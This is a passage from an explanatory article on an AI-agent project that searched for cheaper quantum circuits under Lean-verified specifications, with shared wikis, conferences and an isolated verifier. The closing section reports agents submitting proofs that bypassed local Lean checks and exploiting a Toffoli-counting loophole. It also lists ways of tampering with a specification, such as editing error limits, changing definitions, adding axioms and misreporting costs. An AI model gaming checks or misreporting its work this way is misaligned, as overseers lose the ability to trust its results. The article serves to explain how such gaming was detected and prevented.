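before any workspace. One pattern in each group of qubits would mean "minus zero". The specification excludes it, so that every momentum has only one representation.

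Next comes the Hamiltonian, H, a matrix that gives the energy of the system and determines how it changes over time. Here it adds up the kinetic energies of the electrons and the alpha particle, the forces that the protons exert on them, and the forces between the moving particles themselves. After a time t, a starting state ψ becomes e^(−iHt)ψ. The circuit has to reproduce this change closely enough that

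‖W(ψ, 0) − e^(iφ)(e^(−iHt)ψ, 0)‖ ≤ 0.01.

W is the operation the circuit performs, and each 0 stands for workspace qubits that are all 0. The phase φ has no effect on any measurement. The double bars denote the distance between the two states as vectors, and a limit of 0.01 keeps the probability of any measurement result within one percentage point of the exact value. The comparison includes the workspace, so a circuit that leaves values there will usually fail.

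The inequality must hold for every arrangement of the protons, so an agent can't rely on a convenient one. It must also hold for every permitted starting momentum of the alpha particle, for every division of the electrons between the two spin directions, and for times of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 atomic units. (An atomic unit of time is about 24 billionths of a billionth of a second.)

The only restriction on the starting state ψ is that it must change sign if two electrons with the same spin trade places. All real electrons follow this rule, which physicists call antisymmetry.

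The file also defines the cost using the rules for qubits and T gates described earlier. Agents must prove the cost of all 500 runs, fifty at each of the ten times.

The researchers left the rest of the file as blanks, marked with `sorry`, a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing definition or proof and lets the file compile. The blanks are the circuit, the amount of workspace, and the proofs of correctness and resource use. Each blank has a type, so an agent can fill the circuit blank only with a circuit, and the proofs must establish the statements the researchers have already written.

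The specification fixes how the qubits represent the particles at the start and end of the circuit, but it does not include a method for simulating electrons. The circuit may use another representation in between. The best fusion circuit does this at every walk step, converting the electrons' representation from momenta to positions and back.

The other four specifications follow the same plan with different conditions.

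| Problem | Where the circuit must work | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | All antisymmetric electron states on the grid | Distance of 0.01 from the exact state |
| Photochemistry | All states of the 5,616 particle qubits | Distance of 0.01 from the exact state |
| Cytochrome P450 | All energy states up to 0.1 hartree above the lowest, with a weaker condition above that | Root-mean-square error of 0.001 hartree |
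| Arcsine | All 16,777,217 inputs from −1 to 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Parallel search | All sets of marked items of a known size | No wrong answers |

### How a circuit with no gates could have passed

The hartree is the unit of energy that quantum chemists use, and the cytochrome P450 circuit has to estimate energies to within a thousandth of one. At the end of a run, the machine measures a register of b qubits and gets a whole number y. An ordinary computer then converts y into an energy:

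estimate = E_off + s × |cos(πy/2ᵇ)|.

The researchers let the agents choose b, E_off and s along with the circuit because two established methods for this kind of calculation use the same formula with different values for these numbers.

If the specification had asked only for the molecule's lowest energy, an agent could have set s to 0 and E_off to a number within 0.001 hartree of the right answer. The formula would then give that number for any value of y, so a circuit with no gates would meet the specification with a T-gate count of zero, the lowest possible. The agent would still need to know the lowest energy, but ordinary computers can now calculate it for this model.

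To prevent this, the researchers required the same circuit and formula to work for every energy state within 0.1 hartree of the lowest. A preset number would fail, because even one in the middle of this range would be off by 0.05 hartree at either end, fifty times the permitted error. Random estimates wouldn't help either, because a circuit that ignores its input gives the same distribution of estimates for every state. Such a circuit could pass only if the range were no wider than 0.002 hartree.

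The specification doesn't require accurate energies for states above the range, but the circuit's estimates for them may not fall more than 0.001 hartree below the top of the range (again as a root-mean-square error). This keeps high-energy states from being mistaken for low-energy ones.

The wider requirement makes little difference to a circuit that does the intended computation. It adds less than 1% to the number of walk steps in the published design on which the researchers based their baseline. Their appendix presents the circuit with no gates as a problem that the specification avoids, not as something an agent tried.

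The parallel-search specification prevents a different shortcut by requiring programs to finish with a correct answer with probability 1. Otherwise, an agent could have reduced the number of rounds by accepting a small chance of failure, and the result would not have been comparable with methods that never fail.

### What the specifications allowed and ruled out

A specification can also block a good idea or make one possible. The clearest case is the antisymmetry condition in the fusion problem, which prevents two electrons with the same spin from occupying the same point. A point therefore holds at most two electrons, one of each spin. The agents proved this limit in Lean and used a circuit that gives the right interaction for up to two electrons on a point and the wrong one for three or more. This shortcut is central to the largest saving in the fusion circuit. Lean would have rejected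 the circuit if the specification had required it to work on every state of the qubits.

The restriction excludes nothing a physicist would want to simulate, but the starting state must be prepared in antisymmetric form for the proof to apply.

For photochemistry, the researchers required the circuit to work on all states, including ones that no real set of electrons can be in, to match the published baseline. This meant that agents could not use shortcuts that relied on the antisymmetry of electron states. Shirobokov and colleagues cite this as an example of a limit they imposed, and note that agents "cannot optimize beyond" the specifications.

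The photochemistry specification is stricter than its baseline in another respect. The published estimate limits the error only in the part of the result where the workspace has returned to 0, while the new specification also counts the part where it hasn't. By that standard, the published circuit's error is guaranteed only to be at most about 0.041, four times the limit the agents had to meet.

The restriction for cytochrome P450 concerns the Hamiltonian. The model has 58 orbitals, the states that electrons can occupy, and its table of forces between electrons has 58⁴ entries (about 11 million), many of them equal. Chemists compress this table by factorizing it, which means approximating it with a formula built from smaller tables. A better factorization can make the circuit much smaller, and Shirobokov and colleagues credit this approach with recent gains in the field.

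The researchers used a published factorization with 126 squared terms and didn't let the agents change it. They wanted to separate improvements in the circuit from improvements in the compression, which ordinary computers can work on. This makes the 2.49× reduction easier to interpret, since none of it comes from a shorter description of the molecule. But it also kept the agents from trying what may have been the most promising way to get a larger reduction.

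### Choosing the problems

Choosing the problems took expertise too. For all three simulations, the researchers picked systems for which other groups or some of their own members had already published detailed resource estimates. Guang Hao Low, who led the study behind the cytochrome P450 baseline, co-wrote the new paper, as did Rubin, who led the fusion study. Their firsthand knowledge of these designs must have helped the team write faithful specifications.

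Published models can omit details that a Lean file must include. The photochemistry study, for example, did not give the masses it used for the atomic nuclei, so the researchers calculated them by subtracting the mass of the electrons from the standard masses of the isotopes.

The cytochrome P450 problem is a less obvious choice because ordinary computers can already calculate the energies of the 58-orbital model. Chemists want to know the energy order of several closely spaced spin states, but the model can't determine it. The two closest states differ by less than the permitted error of 0.001 hartree, and the orbitals that the model leaves out affect the energies by more than that.

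Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge all this. They chose the model because earlier resource estimates use it as a standard benchmark, and they expect the circuit improvements to carry over to the larger models that chemists would need. That is a good reason to use it for comparing circuits, but running this particular circuit would not reveal how the enzyme's spin states are ordered.

### Strengthening the baselines

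The size of a reduction depends as much on the old circuit as on the new one. For the two chemistry problems, the researchers' policy was to lower the published estimate before comparing anything with it.

For photochemistry, the researchers only had to apply a later proof, by two of the original authors, that such a simulation needs fewer walk steps. Cytochrome P450 took more work. The researchers combined suggestions from several papers and searched for the best balance between qubits and gates. They also found and corrected an error in the published estimate, which had compared energies from two slightly different Hamiltonians and so overstated the resources the calculation needed.

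The policy removed an apparent success in parallel search. When several searches run at once for a single marked item, the best published method needs about 7% more rounds than the agents' programs. The researchers noticed that combining it with another published method does exactly as well as the agents' programs, so they report a tie. They made no such combinations for searches with several marked items, where most of the baselines come from single papers. Some of the agents' programs for those searches are new combinations of published parts, so with more effort the researchers might have found stronger baselines there too.

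For fusion, the researchers used the better of two estimates in the 2024 study and added no later improvements. They also left the arcsine baseline as published in 2018, although they mention in a footnote that a recent circuit for part of the square root could reduce the resources it needs by up to a factor of three. With that change, the 290× reduction could shrink to a little under 100×. The comparison still favors the baseline in other ways, since the baseline leaves out some of the circuit and allows a larger error than the agents' version. But 290× is the project's most widely quoted figure, and the one for which the researchers identified a stronger comparison and didn't use it.

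### Explaining the finished circuits

A Lean proof establishes that a circuit works, but it may not show a reader why the circuit needs fewer gates. After the search, the researchers compared the verified circuits with the baselines part by part. In the cytochrome P450 circuit, they traced 96% of the T gates saved in each walk step to one technique, which the agents had used in two places.

For parallel search, the researchers sorted some of the agents' methods into two groups. Methods in the first group combine published routines in a new order, with ordinary program logic deciding which runs next. Methods in the second change what happens to the quantum state during the search. A score in rounds doesn't show which group a method belongs to, but the second group is more interesting to someone looking for new quantum algorithms. Shirobokov and colleagues think this kind of interpretation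 will remain part of the human role, because it helps researchers decide what to study next.

### Whether the researchers steered the search

Shirobokov and colleagues write that they did not seed the runs with domain knowledge or steer the research while it was underway, though their workflow allows both. This is plausible if it means nobody suggested circuit designs to the agents, but people did influence the search through more than the specifications.

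Each researcher chose a team's models and prompts, the software that ran it, and how its agents divided the work. A prompt can contain a good deal of expertise. Even assigning one agent only to error analysis requires knowing that the errors will be difficult to analyze. The researchers made these choices before the runs, so they don't contradict the claim about steering, but they gave the researchers another way to pass on what they knew.

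The arcsine search is harder to reconcile with the claim. The agents first worked with kickmix, a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can test quickly. The researchers expected a wider choice of gates to allow better circuits, and instructed the agents to use Lean to continue from their best kickmix circuit. This human decision about where to search next was based on knowledge of quantum circuits, and it led to an even more efficient circuit.

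Still, the instruction concerned the method, not the design. For a while after the change, the agents kept producing circuits that kickmix could have handled. They would probably have moved on sooner if the researchers had told them which new gates to use and where.

The researchers also revised specifications when agents found loopholes. Each revision ruled out a particular trick but left the agents to find a real improvement themselves. Still, the researchers made these revisions after seeing what the agents were doing, and the search then continued toward a different target.

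The agents also had expert knowledge from other sources. The main change in the cytochrome P450 circuit builds on a suggestion in an earlier paper, where a simpler version of the idea was slightly worse than the existing design. The researchers label the published baseline "seed" in their diagram of how the photochemistry circuit developed.

News coverage of the announcement gives people a somewhat more active role. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers set the direction of the work, wrote the specifications and supervised the agents' progress. The report does not specify whether supervision meant watching for crashes and loopholes, which would fit the paper's account, or deciding which lines of work should continue. To judge how much the researchers guided the agents, outsiders would need the prompts and a record of what people told the agents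 during each run, in addition to the released code and proofs.

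## How the agent teams divided the work and searched

Once a specification was ready, several researchers each set up an agent team and ran it on the problem. Shirobokov and colleagues did not prescribe a team design, so each researcher decided how to organize the agents.

### From single agents to hierarchies

The simplest team was one agent that kept revising one circuit. An agent working alone sees the whole design, so it can notice when a change to one part makes another part unnecessary. But it also has to handle all the proofs, and the proof files grow with each round of improvements. Shirobokov and colleagues had to keep these files within the agents' context limits, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

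The most elaborate teams were hierarchies with specialized workers. Some workers designed subroutines, some analyzed errors and some wrote Lean proofs.

Subroutines can be separate jobs because the clean-workspace property lets a worker replace one without redoing the proof of the rest of the circuit.

Error analysis means deciding how much of the error allowance each approximation may use. The longest fusion runs contain about 1.36 million walk steps, and the whole run may be off by at most 0.01. If the errors added up and every step had an equal share, each step could be off by only about seven billionths. In the finished cytochrome P450 circuit, approximations inside the walk steps change the Hamiltonian by at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ hartree. The proof shows that this error plus the error of the energy measurement stays within the permitted 0.001 hartree.

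Several workers can also write proofs at the same time. Lean lets an unfinished proof use a lemma (a smaller theorem) that nobody has proved yet, as long as `sorry` marks the gap. One worker can assemble the main argument while others prove the lemmas it needs. The final submission must not contain any gaps.

The work of reducing the number of qubits is harder to divide. In the fusion circuit, 213 of the 390 workspace qubits form a common pool that every subroutine borrows from and returns clean. The pool has to be large enough for the subroutine that needs the most, so saving ten qubits in any other subroutine leaves the total unchanged. A worker that sees only its own part can't tell whether its saving lowers the total, so some agent or person has to keep track of the whole circuit.

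### What every team had in common

All the teams on a problem worked from the same specification, submitted their circuits to the same verifier and followed the same rules for sharing results through the wiki and conferences. Q × T was counted the same way for every team, so their circuits could be compared directly, with a lower value being better. Teams could also use each other's lemmas because they relied on the same definitions.

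The prompts all asked for lower cost in general terms and did not suggest ideas for the particular problem, because the researchers had put their expertise into the specification.

Leaving ideas out of the prompts probably had other advantages. If every prompt had recommended the same technique, the teams would have been more likely to try similar approaches, making it less useful to run several of them. It would also have been harder to tell which ideas came from the agents. The disadvantage is that an agent may spend hours rediscovering something an expert could have told it in a sentence, so a group that only wanted the best possible circuit would have good reason to give hints.

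### The search loop

Within these rules, the teams' work followed a common cycle.

A team started from the published baseline or from the best verified circuit in the wiki. The wiki's circuit was easier to start from because it came with a complete list of gates and working proofs. A published design often gives only equations and gate counts for its main parts, so a team starting from one had to work out the remaining details before Lean could check anything.

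An agent then proposed a change. Proofs take a lot of work, so it helps to estimate the savings first, and a simple script is enough to show which part of the circuit to work on. In the cytochrome P450 baseline, for example, each walk step has 45,800 T gates, excluding reflections and some control operations. Rotations and the lookup of their angles use 37,688 of these, and swaps between qubits use 928. Halving the gates for rotations and angle lookup would remove 41% of the total, while halving those for swaps would remove only 1%. The agents' final circuit improves both parts.

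The estimate also has to include qubits. A change that removes 10% of the T gates but adds 5% more qubits lowers Q × T by only 5.5%, since 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945. If the extra qubits are needed only when other workspace is idle, they may not raise the peak qubit count, in which case Q × T falls by the full 10%.

Agents could use any tools at this stage. They could work out an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, simulate a small version of the circuit, run a numerical optimization or send a large calculation to a remote computing cluster. None of this had to count as proof, because its purpose was to help the team decide what to try next.

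Numerical work could also supply an input to the proof itself. The number of walk steps in the cytochrome P450 circuit depends partly on a proved upper limit on the molecule's lowest energy. Any approximate state of the electrons provides such a limit, because its average energy can't be below the lowest one. The best circuit's proof uses an approximate state built from 3,000 arrangements of the electrons. Lean only has to check this state's energy, regardless of how the state was found or whether a better one exists. That energy is 0.31 hartree below the baseline's limit, and the lower limit accounts for nearly all of a 3% reduction in the number of walk steps.

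If a change looked promising, the agents next had to write the complete circuit and prove its correctness and resource use. Lean reports where a proof fails and what remains to be proved. For example, if an agent states that a subroutine uses at most 1,000 T gates but writes one with 1,004, Lean reports that 1,004 ≤ 1,000 remains to be proved. Because that is false, the agent has to remove four gates or correct its figure.

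Most errors are less clear. A proof that an ancilla returns to 0 may fail because the circuit fails to reset it, or because the agent omitted a step from a valid argument. Lean's message may look the same in both cases. Simulating a small version of the circuit can help, since an ancilla that ends at 1 shows the circuit is wrong. If the small version works, the agent has some reason to keep the circuit and repair the proof.

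When Lean accepted everything, the team could submit the circuit to the verifier. A verified circuit with a large enough improvement became the new starting point for every team. The early arcsine search went faster because testing a kickmix circuit takes seconds and needs no Lean proof.

Shirobokov and colleagues plotted the cost of the verified fusion circuits over the course of the search. The cost drops markedly at iteration 49, but the final circuit does not include the change behind that drop. A team that kept every successful change and only added to it could have missed the better design.

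### Systems with a fixed structure

Many earlier systems for AI-driven discovery fix the search procedure before a run begins. A well-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (2026) describes the general method. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The system prompts a language model to improve the program, and may also show it another high-scoring program or a summary of earlier attempts. The evaluator tests and scores each new version, and the cycle repeats until the system returns the program with the best score. Gu and colleagues used an evolutionary method of this type for their quantum circuits.

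In such systems, the language model proposes the next candidate, but a human-written algorithm selects which past candidates the model sees. *AgentDiscover* (2026) calls this ironic because the aim is to surpass human design, yet the model has no control over the search procedure. The paper also argues that no single search strategy is best for every problem. In its own system, a coding agent replaces the proposal-only model and keeps revising candidates while a fixed evaluator scores them. The single-agent teams in the quantum project were similar in this respect.

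A fixed loop can still work well when candidates are easy to score. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had suggested quantum circuits for molecular simulations with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimized ones. The circuits were small enough to run on Google's existing Willow processor.

AlphaEvolve's method could in principle use Lean as the evaluator. But a circuit for thousands of qubits may need a long proof, and nearly every first draft of a long proof fails. If the evaluator returned only a score, a nearly finished proof would score no better than a hopeless one. An agent learns much more from each failure if it can read the error, repair one lemma and try again.

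Other systems give each agent a set role. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes the Gemini-based Co-Scientist as a group of specialized agents that generate, evaluate and refine hypotheses. Researchers have used it on problems such as antimicrobial resistance and liver fibrosis. Nobody can check a hypothesis about liver fibrosis by running a program, so it makes sense to have some agents criticize the others' proposals. The quantum project had less need to require each team to have a reviewer, because the verifier would reject a faulty proof from any team.

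Ren and colleagues also used a fixed structure for QEDIA, their Lean library for quantum programs. A leader agent coordinates subagents that write the proofs. It checks whether the Lean statements express the intended mathematics, and inspects the finished files for gaps and settings that bypass Lean's checks. This arrangement suits QEDIA because its programs were already known, whereas a team searching for new circuits might have to abandon a design after doing much of the proof.

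Teamwork, part of Google's Antigravity software, is a more general framework for agent teams. Google (2026) describes teams that collaborate, criticize one another's work and keep improving it over hours or days. Using the Gemini 3.7 Flash model, Teamwork solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, which the agents proved and verified in Lean. In November, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* also announced results in chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering, all from work with human experts.

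Teamwork organizes the agents within a team. The quantum project left that organization to each researcher, who could run a ready-made framework as one of the teams. Google developed both Teamwork and the quantum project, but that does not mean any quantum team used Teamwork. Shirobokov and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist as examples of a different approach, not as parts of their own system.

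### What the paper does not give

The paper reports that seven teams took part in the photochemistry search but does not give the number of agents in each team, the running time, the computing cost or the full prompts. Conferences took place every four hours, and one published exchange about the fusion circuit continued over two sessions, so that search must have lasted at least four hours. The plots show cost falling over iterations, each of which could have taken minutes or days.

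This makes the search method hard to evaluate, though it doesn't affect whether the circuits are correct. For example, the paper does not report which team setup produced which result, so readers can't tell whether the hierarchies did better than the single agents. Even with that information, a fair comparison would need to account for how much computing each team used, because a hierarchy with twenty workers can use far more than one agent in the same time. The teams also built on one another's circuits, so the team that submitted the best one may owe much of its success to a team with a different setup.

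Without the costs, it is also difficult to judge who else could use the method. A university group might be able to afford a search that cost a few thousand dollars but not several million. The group could run its own agents on the released specifications and compare their circuits with Google's. But if its circuits were worse, it would not know whether its agents were less capable or had less computing time.

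## How teams shared results and ideas

Teams working on the same problem shared finished work through the wiki and discussed unfinished ideas at the conferences. Shirobokov and colleagues set common rules for both.

### What the wiki contains

The wiki has one directory for each problem. Version control keeps the earlier versions of every file, so a team can go back to an older circuit if a later change doesn't help. In the fusion directory, `history.md` lists the verified records (the circuits that became the wiki's best solution) and the teams credited for each. The other contents vary in reliability.

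| Part of the directory | Contents | Check before it enters the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Best solution | The best circuit accepted so far, with its proofs | The verifier checks it in full against the fixed specification |
| Reusable Lean files | Lemmas and other pieces that don't form a complete solution | Lean must compile them with the shared library |
| Idea notes | Summaries that label ideas as verified, promising or dead ends, plus short technical lessons | Review only |

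A machine checks the best solution, so a team can build on another team's proof without anyone reading it. Manual review would have slowed the teams considerably, because proofs about large quantum programs can run to many thousands of lines, and someone would have had to read the new parts after each improvement.

The reusable Lean files save teams from proving the same thing twice. For example, the proof that at most two electrons can share a grid point applies to any fusion circuit, so every team could use one team's version. A borrowed file can compile with a `sorry` in place of a proof, but the verifier would reject any solution that relied on it.

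The idea notes warrant more caution because Shirobokov and colleagues describe them as "reviewed summaries rather than formal proofs" and don't specify whether people or agents reviewed them. The label "verified" applies only to the idea itself, not to every claim the note makes about it.

A note on a dead end should include a concrete obstruction, such as a numerical counterexample or a lemma proved in Lean. For example, the fusion circuit uses a shortcut that is wrong for three or more electrons on a point. Suppose a team wanted to use it in the photochemistry problem, whose specification covers every state of the qubits. A state with three electrons on one point would then be a counterexample. Recording it would save other teams from trying the same thing. They could also see that the obstacle is the specification, and that the shortcut could work in a problem restricted to antisymmetric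 states.

Labeling an idea without giving a reason could do harm. For example, if a note had called the published forerunner of the main cytochrome P450 improvement a dead end without explaining why, later teams might not have found the better version.

### When a new circuit replaces the old one

To replace the wiki's best solution, a team's circuit must pass another automatic check by the verifier and then have a cost at least 5% lower than the current best. Researchers can change this 5% default.

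The threshold exists because each update creates work for the other teams. A team halfway through a proof about the old circuit has to decide whether to finish it or move its idea to the new circuit, where some of its lemmas may no longer apply. That extra work could easily outweigh a half-percent saving. Under the 5% rule, the fusion circuit could have had at most 48 updates between the baseline and its final cost, an 11.8-fold reduction.

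The disadvantage is that small improvements may stay within the team that found them. If two teams each find a different 3% saving, neither can update the wiki's best solution, even though the two together might save 5.9%. The 3% reduction in walk steps in the final cytochrome P450 circuit would not have been enough by itself either. A team in this position can keep working until its savings add up to 5%, or it can share the idea in a note or at a conference.

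For problems that already have an established solution, a smaller reduction in cost also qualifies if the new Lean code is at least 20% shorter. For example, a circuit with a 1% lower cost and 25% less code would qualify. Shorter code alone is not enough, so every update still lowers the cost.

Shirobokov and colleagues added this second route to keep the growing proof files within the agents' context limits. Lean also takes longer to compile long files, which slows each round of editing and rechecking a proof.

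New teams don't have to start from the wiki's best solution, so they can try a different design from the beginning. To become the best solution, that design might have to improve a lot, because it must beat a circuit that other teams have refined many times. In the meantime, the team can share the design's useful parts as Lean files or describe the approach as promising.

### How the conferences worked

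Every four hours, the teams met on a shared forum open to all participating researchers and to agents running on different software. Agents asked questions, challenged one another's claims and proposed circuits for other teams to test. The discussion rules encouraged agents to reply directly to other teams instead of posting separate progress reports.

Shirobokov and colleagues show one exchange from the fusion search, in which each post replies to the one before. The exchange was part of a longer effort by Teams 2 and 3, with input from Team 1, to shrink a register of workspace qubits that the circuit's subroutines share. The teams reduced this register from 288 to 231 qubits over five wiki records, and the exchange took place between the first and second.

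This kind of discussion suits a shared register well, because a proposal to narrow the register fails if even one subroutine doesn't fit. A team that has worked on that subroutine may notice the problem immediately, while the proposing team might discover it only after writing much of the proof.

The 57 qubits saved are also only a little over 1% of the circuit's total, well below the default threshold for even one update. The five records must therefore have included other savings, unless they qualified through shorter code or a lower threshold. This is one reason it can be hard to credit a record to a single idea.

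The exchange continued over two sessions four hours apart, which gave agents time to simulate a small circuit, redo a resource estimate or try to prove a lemma before they replied. A continuous chat would have allowed faster answers but could have interrupted agents during long proofs.

A claim an agent posted at a conference counted as a result only after the verifier had accepted it and the team had published it in the wiki. This applied to resource estimates as well as claims that a circuit worked. For example, an agent might announce a 30% reduction in resources based on a script that left out some of the workspace. Other teams could investigate the idea, but the estimate didn't count as a result, even if many agents found it convincing.

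### Why there were two channels

At a conference, a team could ask other teams about an idea before trying to prove it. Another team might already know why the idea would fail, or have the missing lemma. The first team could also leave the proof to a team better placed to write it. If teams had shared only proved results, each idea would have stayed with one team until that team finished the proof.

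With conferences alone, a team that joined late would have had to read through old discussions to learn which proposals had survived, and it would still have needed a complete circuit to start from. The wiki gave late teams a circuit they could use immediately, along with the main lessons from earlier attempts.

The division is not strict, because the wiki also has notes on promising but unproven ideas. But these notes are reviewed summaries kept for later teams, while conference posts are requests for responses. An idea could start as a post, become a note or a partial proof, and end up as part of a verified circuit.

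Sharing results this openly can spread flawed solutions and draw teams toward similar designs. A circuit that exploits a loophole in the specification passes the verifier, so it can become the best solution on the wiki and the starting point for every other team.

### Earlier ways for agents to share work

The closest precedent for the wiki is CORAL (Qu et al., 2026), a system for open-ended search. Each agent works separately, with its own files and work history, but all the agents share an evaluator and a set of folders. They can read these folders, add to them and sort the contents into new ones. The agents coordinate mostly through what they leave there, without a messaging system.

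Qu and colleagues report that CORAL's agents sometimes forget to read the shared folders or add to them. The quantum project's wiki could have had the same problem, and the regular conferences may have helped by giving teams a fixed time to look at one another's work. The wiki also had stricter rules than CORAL's shared memory, which agents can write to on their own initiative. A new best circuit had to pass the verifier and meet a cost threshold to be added to the wiki.

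*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that shared files can help. In its experiments, agents with no assigned roles communicated through a shared directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents matched the success rate of four times as many agents working independently.

In another test, the agents had to make the smallest program they could for recognizing handwritten digits. Four agents sharing a directory got the size down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best earlier solution.

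Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. The quantum project had an unusually clear measure of progress, its verified costs. Shirobokov and colleagues don't report how much computing power their teams used, so it is harder to judge whether it was limited. Park and colleagues' experiments also tested only a shared directory, so they support using a wiki more directly than holding conferences. Park and colleagues note that earlier research on agents exchanging opinions had mixed results, which is a good reason not to treat agreement at a conference as evidence.

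AgentRxiv is modeled on the preprint servers where scientists post papers before peer review. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built it because automated research systems usually worked in isolation and could not use one another's findings. One group of agents, called a laboratory, uploads a paper about its results, and other laboratories can find it by searching the server and build on it.

Unlike a list of gates, a paper can explain why a method works and where it might be useful. But a laboratory that relies on another's paper takes on its mistakes unless it repeats the work. The quantum teams had less need to trust a written account because the wiki supplied the circuit and a proof that Lean could check. The server lets people find papers but provides no discussion in which authors have to answer objections.

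The main cautionary example for the conferences was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Shirobokov and colleagues cite an early study of it, along with AgentRxiv, when they explain that their discussion rules are meant to prevent one-way broadcasting. Other research on Moltbook shows this problem.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that a busy forum can look social even if its agents don't engage with one another. For example, many agents may react to the same popular post or write large numbers of posts that nobody answers. The paper concludes that Moltbook was either a superficial imitation of human online behavior or a form of social behavior very different from human conversation.

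*Form Without Function* (2026) found a similar pattern in a later analysis of posts and comments across the site. The median agent contributed four times, with contributions about eight words long, while the two most active agents each contributed more than 940,000 times. Most comments replied to a post or to a comment directly below it, although the longest chain reached 48 levels.

The paper attributes the lack of longer discussions to agents not having predefined skills for them. If that is right, agents need a place to talk and instructions for holding a discussion, and the conference rules supplied some of those instructions. The quantum teams also had more to talk about than agents on a general social network, since they were all trying to improve the same circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues don't report any conferences without the rule on direct replies, so it is unclear how much of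 the useful discussion came from the rule and how much from the shared problem.

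## How submissions were checked, and what the checks caught

An agent that writes Lean proofs has to be able to edit files, so it can also edit the problem's specification. Suppose the specification allows an error of 0.01 and the agent's best circuit has an error of 0.02. The agent could improve the circuit or change 0.01 to 0.02 in its copy of the file. Lean would accept a valid proof either way, because it checks the proof against whatever statement the file contains.

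Other changes are harder to spot. A theorem that limits the number of T gates in a circuit relies on a definition of how to count them, which may be several files away. If an agent alters that definition, the theorem reads the same but means something else. An agent could also add an axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof, or turn off some of the checks in its workspace. Shirobokov and colleagues list these risks, along with misreported resource use. They therefore put the verifier outside the agents' workspace and had it compare every submission with a specification that the agents couldn't edit.

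Lean's developers recommend similar caution. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. That classification is advice about how carefully to check them, not a finding that AI models usually cheat.

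### The three conditions

The verifier rebuilds each submission in a clean, isolated environment and accepts it only if it meets all three of these conditions.

| Condition | Example of a submission that fails |
|---|---|
| The target theorems and every definition beneath them match the specification | The agent proves an error limit of 0.02 instead of 0.01 |
| The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms and leave no blanks | The agent adds the hardest lemma as a new axiom |
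| The proved cost equals the claimed cost | The team claims 1,000 T gates but has proved a limit of 1,200 |

The standard axioms are general principles of logic that have nothing to do with quantum computing. One of them treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.

Allowing only these axioms also rules out compiled code, a convenient way to do large calculations. Lean can accept the result of compiled code, but it records an additional axiom when it does, because a compiler fault could lead to a false theorem. A proof about the arcsine circuit therefore can't just run compiled code on all 16,777,217 inputs, and Lean's trusted core has to check the whole argument.

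### The Comparator and the frozen specification

The verifier uses Lean's *Comparator*, a tool that Lean's developers built for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Comparator takes a challenge file, which contains a theorem without its proof, and a solution file, which contains the same theorem with a proof. In this project, the specification is the challenge and the agents' submission is the solution.

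The Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can change on the computer, because a Lean file can run other programs while it compiles, and those could tamper with the checker. The tool then exports the definitions and proofs as data, compares the two sets of theorem statements and everything they depend on, looks for forbidden axioms, and finally rechecks the submitted proofs with Lean's trusted core. Disabling checks in its own workspace therefore doesn't help an agent.

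The comparison is meaningful only if the specification stays the same throughout, so the researchers tied each specification to a saved version in their code repository. If they revise a specification, they create a new version, and any circuit that passed under the old one has to pass again before anyone can rely on it.

The Comparator offers less protection when the solver has to fill in definitions as well as proofs. In an example from Lean's documentation, the solver must fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. But the solver could fill the blank with the hypothesis itself. The proof would then be trivial, because every statement is equivalent to itself, and the question would remain open. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution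 fills in a definition.

The quantum specifications have blanks of this kind, because agents supply the circuit, the number of ancillas and the claimed cost. An agent could define the claimed cost as "whatever this circuit costs" and prove it without counting a single gate. The condition on costs prevents this by requiring an explicit figure. For the cytochrome P450 circuit, that figure is

333 × 1,310,839,337 = 436,509,499,221.

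The blank for the circuit is less of a problem, since any circuit that meets the specification is a legitimate answer, as long as the specification sets the right requirements.

### What went wrong during the searches

The failures that Shirobokov and colleagues describe include candidates with faulty proofs that had bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' workspace, and resource estimates from scripts that turned out to be wrong. The verifier and criticism at the conferences filtered these out.

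Other failures came from loopholes in the specifications. In one case, agents exploited how a specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered the score without improving the circuit. The verifier can't catch an exploit like this because the submission satisfies the specification as written. The researchers and teams closed such loopholes by revising the specifications.

The paper doesn't explain the Toffoli trick or name the problem it affected. The final specifications for the three simulations require every Toffoli gate to be broken down into Clifford and T gates, and the correctness proof covers the decomposed circuit. The count therefore doesn't depend on a separate value assigned to Toffoli gates.

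The paper also doesn't report how many submissions failed, how many loopholes the agents found or how long those loopholes went unnoticed, so readers can't tell whether agents tried to cheat often or mostly made ordinary mistakes. A candidate that bypassed the local checks could result from either, since an agent might turn off a slow check to save time and leave it off by mistake.

There could also be loopholes that nobody has noticed. Researchers would be suspicious of a sudden tenfold saving but might mistake a 3% saving for a normal improvement. They compared the finished circuits with the baselines part by part, which provides some reassurance. For cytochrome P450, one technique explains nearly all the T gates saved in each walk step, so there is little room for a large hidden loophole.

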